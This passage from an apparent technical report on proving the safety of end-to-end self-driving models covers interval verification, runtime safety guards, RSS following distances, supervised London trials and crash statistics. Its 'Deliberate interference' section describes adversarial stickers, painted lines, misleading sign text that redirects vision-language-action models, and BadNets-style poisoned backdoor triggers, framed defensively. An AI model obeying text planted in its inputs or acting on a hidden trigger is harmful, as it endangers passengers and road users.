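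### Checking between the tested conditions

A model can pass tests in clear air and in thick fog but fail in light fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used formal verification to look for such gaps. They trained small end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, some only in clear weather and others also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks controlled only the steering, and the speed was held at 20 mph.

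For each position on the road, Ghalan and colleagues took one clear image and one in the difficult condition, then defined every blend between them:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear)

Here s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for the full condition. A method called bound propagation then calculates limits on the steering for all values of s. For example, if an input lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the network multiplies it by 3, the result must lie between 0.6 and 1.2. Repeating such calculations through every layer gives a range that the steering cannot leave, though the range may be wider than necessary. To tighten it, Ghalan and colleagues divided s into 16 intervals at each position and calculated the limits for each interval separately.

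The network passes if no combination of fog strengths along the road can push the average steering change beyond the amount that would take the car out of its lane. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At 20 mph, a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that space in 1.85 seconds, the assumed duration of an error.

Excluding the clear drives, the calculation agreed with the simulated driving in all six cases on a motorway and four of six on a city road. The motorway agreement is partly to be expected, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds based on how cars behaved on that road, although a range of nearby values gave the same results. In the two cases that disagreed, the car stayed in its lane but the calculation did not confirm that it would. The calculation allowed for fog or darkness that changed strength at every position, which did not happen in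 any simulated drive.

On the city road, the network trained only in clear weather showed larger errors between the tested conditions:

| Condition | Average steering change at full strength, as a share of the limit | Largest change at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at 41% strength |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at 60% strength |

The network would have passed in both cases if it had been checked only at full strength. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the cars at intermediate strengths, so the results do not show that intermediate fog caused a crash. At full strength, the cars left their lane on every lap even though the calculated average was within the limit. Averaging along the road may have hidden a large error on one bend, or the car's drift may have led to images that the calculation did not include.

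A blend of a clear image and a foggy one may also look different from real light fog. The method could not handle CARLA's rain, which changes randomly from frame to frame. The largest network had about 102,000 neurons, far fewer than a modern driving model, and verification takes more computation as networks grow. For now, formal verification is useful for finding conditions to examine in driving tests, and it requires access to the network's weights.

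### Deliberate interference

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to what a model senses, made to cause it to fail. Safety estimates based on ordinary traffic do not cover attacks, because an attacker chooses the conditions. An altered sign that would appear by chance once in a billion journeys can affect every passing car if someone puts it up deliberately.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A sign-recognition network misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The share of cars that would fail to stop could be smaller, because a car that stores its sign readings might need only one correct reading to stop. If the network had an independent 15.2% chance of reading the sign correctly in each frame, it would do so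 at least once in ten frames 81% of the time. Consecutive frames are similar, however, so the real chance could be much lower.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that some published attacks worked reliably against particular production cars but much less often across the range of cars they tested. Many of the cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it, which made signs harder to hide. Testing an attack on a research network can therefore reveal a possible weakness, but not how often a production car will fail.

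End-to-end models can also respond to altered road markings, even without a separate sign or lane detector. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues added painted lines to roads in the CARLA simulator and caused research models to leave their intended path, especially in right turns. On a real road, dirt, shadows, worn paint and a changing viewpoint could weaken the effect, so engineers need to repeat the most serious cases on a closed track. They should measure the car's path, because an attack may change a network's internal outputs without making the car drive dangerously.

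Vision-language-action models can read, so text in the scene could also be used to attack them. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put misleading instructions on signs. The signs changed a research driving model's decision in about 80% of cases, and the method also worked on a small robotic car. A change in the model's stated decision may not change its path, since Manalu and colleagues found that editing a model's written reasoning moved its path only modestly. But a sign is part of the camera image and could affect the path directly, so a closed-loop test has to check both the decision and the path.

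Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone inserts misleading examples into the training data. The model may then drive normally until it sees a particular trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a sign-recognition network to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them. The network remained accurate on signs without the sticker, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem. Some of the effect survived when they retrained the network for another task, which matters to companies that adapt one foundation model for several cars.

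Wayve's many data sources can dilute the influence of any one, but they also give an attacker more places to introduce false examples. A developer can record where each clip came from, restrict who can change it, and check for groups of clips with unusual driving or the same small visual pattern. It can also train a model without a suspicious source and see whether the behaviour disappears. These checks can't guarantee that a trigger is absent, because engineers may never think to test for the right one.

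Defences against altered scenes also have limits. Training on attacked images makes a model more resistant to similar attacks but may not protect it against new ones. Keeping the model's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attack developed on one network sometimes works on another. Ghalan and colleagues note a recommendation to include such transferred attacks in tests. Lidar can confirm that a painted shape is flat but cannot show whether the words on a sign are genuine. A map can show that a stop sign should be present, but it may be out of date. Wayve's system does not rely on high-definition maps. Engineers should give testers the details of each defence and let them try to defeat it, because an attack designed for the undefended model may fail where a slightly different one would succeed.

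## Adding independent safety checks in the car

Testing cannot show that an end-to-end driving model will never plan a dangerous path, so engineers can add a check that rejects such paths while the car is driving. The check can be far simpler than the driving model because it only has to determine whether a planned path would leave the car unable to avoid a crash, not work out how to get through a busy junction. If it rejects the path, the car falls back on a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to analyse fully, such as braking in its lane.

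*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common version of this design, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller normally drives, a baseline controller can carry out a fixed safe response, and a decision module switches between them. The advanced controller can be an end-to-end model, because the safety argument depends on the other two parts.

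### One cycle and its timing

A typical cycle works like this:

1. The driving model plans a path.
2. The check calculates where the car would be at the next decision and where other road users could be by then.
3. If the car could still carry out its fallback safely from there, the controller follows the path.
4. If not, the car starts the fallback that the check approved one cycle earlier.
5. The driving model takes over again once the situation is safe by a clear margin, so that the car does not keep switching back and forth.

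The check has to fit into the time between decisions. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for a check in a 100-millisecond cycle. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) starts from a research model that runs 45 times a second, or once every 22 milliseconds, which would leave 78 milliseconds of the same cycle. Engineers can also run the check on a separate processor, so it can still brake the car if the driving model is late or stops responding.

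The most important delay is the time between the car ahead starting to brake and the car's own brakes taking effect. For example, if detection takes 0.15 seconds, the wait for the next cycle is up to 0.1 seconds, the check takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds, the total is up to half a second. A car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in half a second.

### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses this delay to calculate a distance that a check can enforce. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

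For a car that follows another, they assume that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time and only then brakes. The smallest safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at no less than b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative value, the safe distance is zero.

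Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

- During the response time, the rear car travels 13.4 × 0.5 = 6.7 metres, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating.
- It is then moving at 14.4 m/s and needs 14.4² / (2 × 4) = 25.92 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 13.4² / (2 × 8) = 11.22 metres.

The safe distance is 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.92 − 11.22 = 21.65, or about 22 metres. Much of this comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. Assuming 8 m/s² for both cars would reduce the distance to 8.7 metres.

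### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, provided their assumptions hold. The two cars cannot collide unless the gap between them first becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the car to respond as the formula assumes, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The same reasoning applies every time the gap becomes unsafe. If several vehicles are nearby, the check calculates an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest.

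*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the rule for following another car with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, and extends the proof to working code. This guards against mistakes in the algebra or code, but not against a wrong sensor reading.

The proof also depends on what other drivers do. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 21.65-metre gap is 2.2 metres too short, and the rear car hits it at about 15 km/h. Engineers could allow for harder braking, but in the extreme the check would treat every moving car as stationary and require a gap of 33 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what one driver may assume about another.

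RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what the car would have to know to apply the formula, including the road's grip, slope and curvature and the state of both cars' brakes and tyres. Sensors also measure distance and speed imperfectly, and there is always some chance of several bad readings in a row. Assuming the worst every time would make the car useless. For example, if a check assumed that the car could brake at only 1 m/s² in case of ice, but that the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s², it would require a gap of 99 metres at 30 mph.

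Their solution is to divide the ODD into small sets of conditions, each with its own limits. The proof then holds within each set, and the uncertainty is whether the car has identified its conditions correctly.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two vehicles come to rest. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the check assumes that the lorry ahead can brake at no more than 3 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry. But the car gets 1.25 metres closer to the lorry before slowing to the same speed, so if it started less than 1.25 metres behind, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

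### A guard around a trained model

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, put rules of this kind around an end-to-end driver. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the design combines a neural network with explicit rules. They used TransFuser v6, a research model from the LEAD project, and kept it frozen, meaning that they did not change its weights. Their guard has three stages:

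- **Read:** It collects the objects the model has detected, the model's bird's-eye-view map and planned path, and the radar readings.
- **Reason:** Five rules turn this information into limits on throttle, braking and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the car's speed.
- **Restrict:** The guard replaces a command outside the limits with the nearest one inside them and leaves all others alone.

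For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in the distance available. At 10 metres, with braking of 4 m/s², this is √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.94 m/s. The guard subtracts the car's current speed from this figure and divides by a constant to get a limit on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). If the car is moving at 11 m/s and the constant is 5 m/s, the limit is (8.94 − 11) / 5 = −0.41. The car then brakes at 41% of full braking even if the model output a throttle command.

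The obstacle rule applies only to objects close to the planned path, so the car does not brake for every vehicle parked at the kerb. It covers any solid object near the path that the radar detects, even if the model does not recognise it. In one test, the guard intervened when the model mistook a painted wall for open road.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard in the same place, but one has objects and layouts like those in training and the other has unfamiliar ones. They ran every route three times.

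| | Familiar: driving score | Familiar: success rate | Unfamiliar: driving score | Unfamiliar: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90.2 | 93.3% | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| Model with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% | 80.0 | 81.3% |

The guard raised the success rate by 10.6 percentage points on unfamiliar routes, but both measures fell slightly on familiar ones. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues explain that the guard can only take options away. This can prevent a crash when the model is about to make a mistake, but it can only reduce progress when the model is already driving well. The loss on familiar routes therefore reflects how often the guard intervenes unnecessarily.

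The one-point fall in the familiar success rate is three runs out of 300 and could be chance. But the success rate also fell in a separate test on Bench2Drive, from 99.0% to 94.8%, which suggests the decline is real.

The guard's main effect was to reduce collisions but increase delay. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and it ran out of time more often. The driving score penalises both collisions and delay, which is why it hardly changed on unfamiliar routes.

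The scores for the model alone come from a public leaderboard, not from a new run on the same computers, so part of the difference may come from the test setup. The setup probably doesn't explain all of the 10.6-point gain, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### Correcting the path instead of braking

When TransFuser v6 planned to drive in the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan a new path. DriveSafer instead creates variations of the planned path, changing direction and speed by 5% and shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the model's second and third choices, then picks the path that scores as safest.

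On NAVSIM, DriveSafer cut the number of scenes with a score of zero from 653 to 340 out of 12,146. Scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the average collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. The scoring uses a map of the road, so a car without detailed maps might benefit less. Sural and Rajkumar also retrained the model to avoid unsafe paths and reported only the combined result, so we don't know how much the runtime selection contributed.

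Guan and Li argue that a safety check that responds only to immediate danger may act too late, or leave the car in a position its driving model cannot handle. They trained networks to estimate which situations the model could handle safely on its own, and from which others a correction could still return the car to one of those situations. Their method corrects the model's output only in the second case. Across 1,708 simulated nuPlan scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48%. They describe the method as guaranteeing safety after recoverable disturbances, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the networks' estimates, which also need to be validated.

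### Checks at NVIDIA, Waymo and Wayve

NVIDIA runs two complete driving systems side by side, Alpamayo and a traceable classical stack. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of the company's presentation, chief executive Jensen Huang says of Alpamayo that "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe". A "policy and safety evaluator" therefore lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident in the result, and otherwise hands over to the classical stack. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths from both stacks in real time and selects one.

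Unlike emergency braking, switching to the classical stack lets the car keep driving after the evaluator rejects Alpamayo's plan. But switching partway through a manoeuvre can be risky. If Alpamayo has begun to pass a skip on the left and the classical stack plans to pass it on the right, the switch could steer the car towards the skip. The evaluator also has to detect Alpamayo's errors when the model's confidence is high. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with both stacks. Its system is Level 2++, and a person still supervises it.

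Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. The layer is itself built with AI techniques such as reinforcement learning. This may help it judge complicated scenes, but it also means engineers cannot verify the whole layer the way they can verify a following-distance formula.

Wayve's approach relies more on learning. The safety map that Shirouzu describes comes from the driving engine, so it could capture dangers that are hard to write rules for, such as a group of children who might run into the road. But Wayve has not explained whether anything outside the network can reject a path that leaves the safe area, or what the car would do next. Unless something outside the network can reject such a path, the map is part of the driving model and not a runtime check.

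### How independent each check is

A check adds most when it works in the cases where the driving model fails. The designs differ in how much they share with the model:

| Design | Separate from the driving model | Shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Research guard | Fixed rules and direct use of radar readings | Detected objects, map and planned path |
| NVIDIA | A classical stack with its own perception and planning | Sensors and training data: not specified |
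| Waymo | A validation layer | Validation signals from the same foundation model |
| Wayve | Not disclosed | The map and path come from the same driving engine |

Suppose a driving model plans 100 paths that would hit a pedestrian. It detected the pedestrian in 60 cases but planned badly, and missed the pedestrian in the other 40. A check that uses the model's detections might stop 59 of the 60 but none of the 40, leaving 41 dangerous paths. If the check had a separate detector that found half of the missed pedestrians, 21 would remain. In a test that supplied correct detections, the same check would appear to stop 98% of dangerous paths, so engineers should measure it on the driving model's actual failures.

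Of the three companies, NVIDIA separates the classical and end-to-end sides most clearly, because it gives the classical side its own safety-certified perception. This does not make the two sides fully independent. Both may miss the same unlit scooter if they use the same dirty camera, or if they learned from recordings with almost no unlit scooters.

Waymo's validation layer is separate from the component that generates paths, but one decoder produces both the paths and the signals used to validate them, so an error in that decoder could affect both. Lidar and radar make it less likely that poor light alone will hide a pedestrian, but they cannot correct a mistake the network makes after combining the sensor data.

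### Reaching a safe stop

The fallback has to work even when part of the car has failed. NVIDIA explains that a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating until it reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop. Braking gently from 30 mph to a stop, at 2 m/s², takes 6.7 seconds and 45 metres, and the car needs working brakes, steering and some view of the road throughout.

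A driverless car needs redundant hardware as well as a software check, because a single fault can disable both the driving model and the check if they run on one computer with one power supply. NVIDIA uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that isolates programs from each other, to keep failures from reaching the vehicle controls. This helps when a program crashes, but protecting against a power loss requires a second computer with its own power supply.

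Engineers also have to choose a way of stopping that suits the situation. Braking in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing. Pulling over takes longer and requires a view of the roadside. It also needs its own safety check because it can cause serious harm, as it did when the robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

### Unnecessary braking

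Even a very accurate check can produce more false alarms than real ones, because dangerous paths are rare. Suppose a car that averages 30 km/h plans one dangerous path every 10,000 km and checks its path ten times a second. It makes 12 million checks over that distance. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily 12 times for each dangerous path.

These false alarms can injure people. If a car at 30 mph brakes hard and the driver behind takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks by 13.4 metres even if both then brake equally hard. A driver following 10 metres behind will hit the car. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible, but a safety assessment still has to count the crash.

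Engineers can require two alarms in a row before the car brakes. This filters out many brief sensor errors but adds a tenth of a second to the response time, which raises the safe following distance in the earlier example from 21.65 to 23.8 metres. They can also use a graded response, as in the research guard, which restricts speed less when its detection of a red traffic light is uncertain.

### Whether rules bring back brittleness

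In the guard study, fixed rules helped most on unfamiliar routes, which is evidence against the broadest form of Wayve's argument that pre-programmed safety rules are brittle. A rule about stopping distance applies equally to a wall, an animal or a fallen load, provided a sensor detects something solid, so the rule does not need to mention every kind of obstacle.

The argument is stronger for rules that enforce traffic law. A car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down bus, or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. A strict rule would block both moves. The guard's extra delays show that a car can get stuck when it has no permitted way forward. Developers can reduce this problem by limiting the absolute veto to physical danger and letting the driving model weigh the other rules.

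Waymo still regards a separate check as essential for driverless operation, and much of the industry seems to agree. Yuji Fujita of the consultancy PwC told the event covered by Nikkei Business that most developers now combine rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judging the situation. His account doesn't establish that their cars crash less as a result.

Engineers can also test Badrinarayanan's point that human drivers become more cautious when they are unsure. They could run Wayve's driving model through the same unfamiliar scenes with its learned map alone and with a fixed stopping-distance check added, then count the crashes prevented, the crashes caused by braking and the times the car got stuck. If the learned map already makes the car slow down early enough, the fixed check should rarely intervene.

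## Collecting evidence on public roads

On a public road, the pedestrians, weather and other drivers are real, so the evidence does not depend on the accuracy of a simulation. But serious crashes are rare, and a company cannot wait for an unproven model to cause them. Developers therefore start with a safety operator in the driving seat. The operator prevents most of the crashes that would show how safe the model is on its own.

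### Wayve and Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved the supervised service in August 2026. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) describes a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, each with a licensed private hire driver at the wheel. Since 3 September, passengers who book an ordinary Uber may be offered one of these cars, which they can decline. Wayve says the service covers all of London except trips to and from the airports.

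On 1 September, two days before the launch, journalists took demonstration rides. During one, the operator briefly took back control at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), a New York Times report in The Irish Times, describes another drive that day in which the driver's hands stayed in his lap. A single ride can easily suggest either that the system needs human intervention or that it doesn't.

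Some passengers have since reported mistakes. In one case, retold by UA.News, a car in Whitehall stopped behind one parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue. The safety driver had to steer around the parked car.

In late November, the service was still a "small fleet" with a safety driver in every car, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments on self-driving*, Khastgir says that technology tested elsewhere cannot be assumed to be ready for London, and that the immediate value of these journeys is the safety evidence they can generate. By early December, Wayve and Uber had not published the service's mileage, takeovers or crashes, so outsiders could not yet use that evidence.

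The evidence may also not apply to the cars that eventually drive themselves. The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* reports that Wayve is using Ford Mustang Mach-Es with cameras and radar as development vehicles, but plans to offer driverless rides in future Nissans.

### What a takeover shows

Engineers often summarise supervised driving with an intervention rate, the number of takeovers per mile. The rate is useful for finding faults, because each takeover marks a moment when a trained person was unhappy with the car's driving, but it is a poor measure of safety, because people take over for very different reasons. The Whitehall car was stuck but apparently in no danger. An operator may also step in to avoid a collision, to spare the passenger a jolt, or because of an unpredictable-looking cyclist that the car would have coped with.

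The rate also depends on the operators and the route. A company that tells its operators to intervene whenever they are unsure will record more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, even with identical software. A falling rate can mean that the model has improved, that the cars have moved to quieter streets, or that operators have come to trust the system too much.

Neither the takeover rate nor the crash count shows how many takeovers prevented a crash. Suppose 15 cars each drive 100 miles a day, or 547,500 miles a year in total, and operators take over 500 times without a single crash. If 10 of those takeovers prevented a crash, the model alone would have crashed about once every 55,000 miles.

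### Replaying takeovers in simulation

To estimate what would have happened without the operator, engineers can replay each takeover in simulation:

1. They rebuild the scene from the car's recordings, starting a few seconds before the takeover.
2. They let the same version of the driving model continue, without the operator's steering or braking.
3. They repeat the run many times, varying how other road users respond.
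4. They record how often the car crashes, and how fast it is going when it does.

If the car crashes in 30 of 100 runs, that takeover counts as 0.3 of a crash. In the London example, 400 takeovers might have no crash risk, 80 a 5% risk and 20 a 30% risk. The estimated total is then 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.3 = 10 crashes.

Step 3 is the weak point because if the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the simulation will miss many of the crashes. Engineers can check that the replay matches the recording up to the takeover, but no recording exists of what would have followed. They can partly compensate by replaying close calls in which the operator did not intervene, since the real outcome is known. They should also report a range of estimates based on different assumptions about how other people react.

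Replays can also test a model on crashes that people caused. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is partly expected, because a system that does not speed or drive drunk removes the cause of many fatal crashes. The experiment also leaves out crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as one robotaxi's collision with an articulated bus.

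### How many miles are enough

Once cars drive without an operator, their crashes can be compared directly with those of human drivers. The simplest calculation assumes that the cars have no crashes at all. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

P(no crash) = e^(−λm)

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when λm is about 3. So if λ is the human crash rate and a fleet drives 3/λ miles without a crash, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower.

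Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Britain has roughly half as many road deaths per mile, so a British benchmark would require about twice the distance.

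Fifteen cars driving a combined 547,500 miles a year would take about 500 years to cover 275 million miles. Crashes of all kinds are far more common than fatal ones. If the benchmark is one crash per 535,000 miles, close to the American average that Feng and colleagues used, the cars would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take three years.

But that benchmark is too strict, because it counts each crash once no matter how many vehicles are involved. When two cars that have each driven 100 miles collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo points out that a fleet's record counts its own vehicles, so the human benchmark should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one crashed vehicle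 per 304,000 miles. The London cars would then need about 910,000 crash-free miles, which would take 20 months.

Requiring no crashes is also a harsh test, because even a very safe fleet gets hit by other drivers. If the London cars crashed 68% less often than the benchmark, they would still have a 62% chance of crashing at least once before completing the required distance. If one crash occurs, the required distance rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

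These calculations apply to driverless miles. If the cars drive the same distance with operators on board, the result shows only that the model and the operators together crash less often than ordinary drivers. The calculations also assume a constant crash rate, although a company will probably update its software many times in three years.

### Larger effects and more frequent outcomes

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are and what kind of crash engineers count. The table below gives the smallest distances at which a result would reach 95% confidence. The human crash rates are for American city streets. For the first three kinds of crash, they are Waymo's benchmarks of 3.77, 1.61 and 0.21 per million miles. The rate for fatal crashes, 0.022 per million miles, is calculated from data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance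 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

| | 20% fewer | 50% fewer | 80% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes expected at the human rate | 70 | 12 | 5 |
| Crashes the fleet has | 56 | 6 | 1 |
| Miles needed: crashes with any injury | 19 million | 3.2 million | 1.3 million |
| Miles needed: crashes with an airbag deployment | 43 million | 7.5 million | 3.1 million |
| Miles needed: crashes with a serious injury or death | 330 million | 57 million | 24 million |
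| Miles needed: fatal crashes | 3.2 billion | 540 million | 230 million |

At these rates, 15 driverless cars could demonstrate an 80% reduction in injury crashes in two and a half years, but demonstrating a 20% reduction would take 34 years. Demonstrating an 80% reduction in fatal crashes would take more than 400 years. With a fleet of 300 cars, each of these times would be 20 times shorter.

A developer should plan for longer distances than these because crash counts vary by chance. Over a distance where the benchmark is 12 crashes, a fleet with half the benchmark crash rate would have six or fewer only about 60% of the time.

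Near misses and hard braking happen more often than injuries, so a small fleet can measure their rates within weeks. These rates are evidence of safety only if they predict injuries, and they may not, since a cautious car might brake hard more often than a human driver and still crash less.

Waymo's early driving in Austin shows how little a year of data from a fleet the size of London's would reveal. Waymo drove 555,000 miles there without a driver in 2024, almost exactly the distance the London cars are assumed to drive in a year. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes, a rate of 3.6 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. With only two crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so Waymo could have been far safer or far more dangerous than human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and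 reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless miles. It had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driving seat by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The reduction varied widely between types of injury crash:

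| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Allowing for random variation in the smaller number, the reduction would be between roughly 79% and 85%. The range for cyclists is wider, from 74% to 94%.

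The benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty than chance. Waymo takes police records from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the available mileage data is an annual average.

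The comparison leaves out some harm. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, the same rule used in police data, so a crash between two other vehicles that swerved to avoid a stopped robotaxi would not appear. The record also does not cover motorways. LBC reports that California banned Waymo's cars from them in November 2026 after several drove into a construction zone.

Waymo includes fatal crashes in its category of serious injuries but says it has not yet driven far enough to draw a separate conclusion about them. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles would be enough only if no one had died.

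### The IIHS comparison

The July 2026 IIHS study is a useful check because Teoh and colleagues made the two sets of crashes comparable in a different way from Waymo. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact between an automated car and another object, while human drivers report few minor crashes. Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards, whereas the IIHS researchers removed automated-car crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police.

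The study began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. It then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or occurred while a person was driving. If a supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent crash, the study still counted the crash as one under automation, so a last-second takeover does not remove the crash from the company's record.

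They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 incidents and judged, for each one, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver, and included every "maybe" in the analysis. Their human benchmark used police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding interstates and freeways.

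| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although it comes from a different method and an earlier period with only 50 million miles. The cyclist result is inconclusive because it rests on three crashes. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and strongly favour its cars, but they count only crashes with injuries.

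Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about one on average over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result.

The two studies differ more in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark includes quieter areas around the city and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. They found that Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 90% in Waymo's own analysis. Their benchmark is easier to reproduce, but Waymo's more closely matches the streets its robotaxis use.

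Teoh and colleagues could not fully match driving conditions either. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers, and 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. These shares may simply reflect where and when robotaxis drive. UA.News cites a University of Central Florida finding that automated cars crash five times more often in low light, but a fair comparison would need the miles each group drives in the dark, which Teoh and colleagues did not have.

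The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so part of the fall in injuries does not come from better driving. That part is probably small, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

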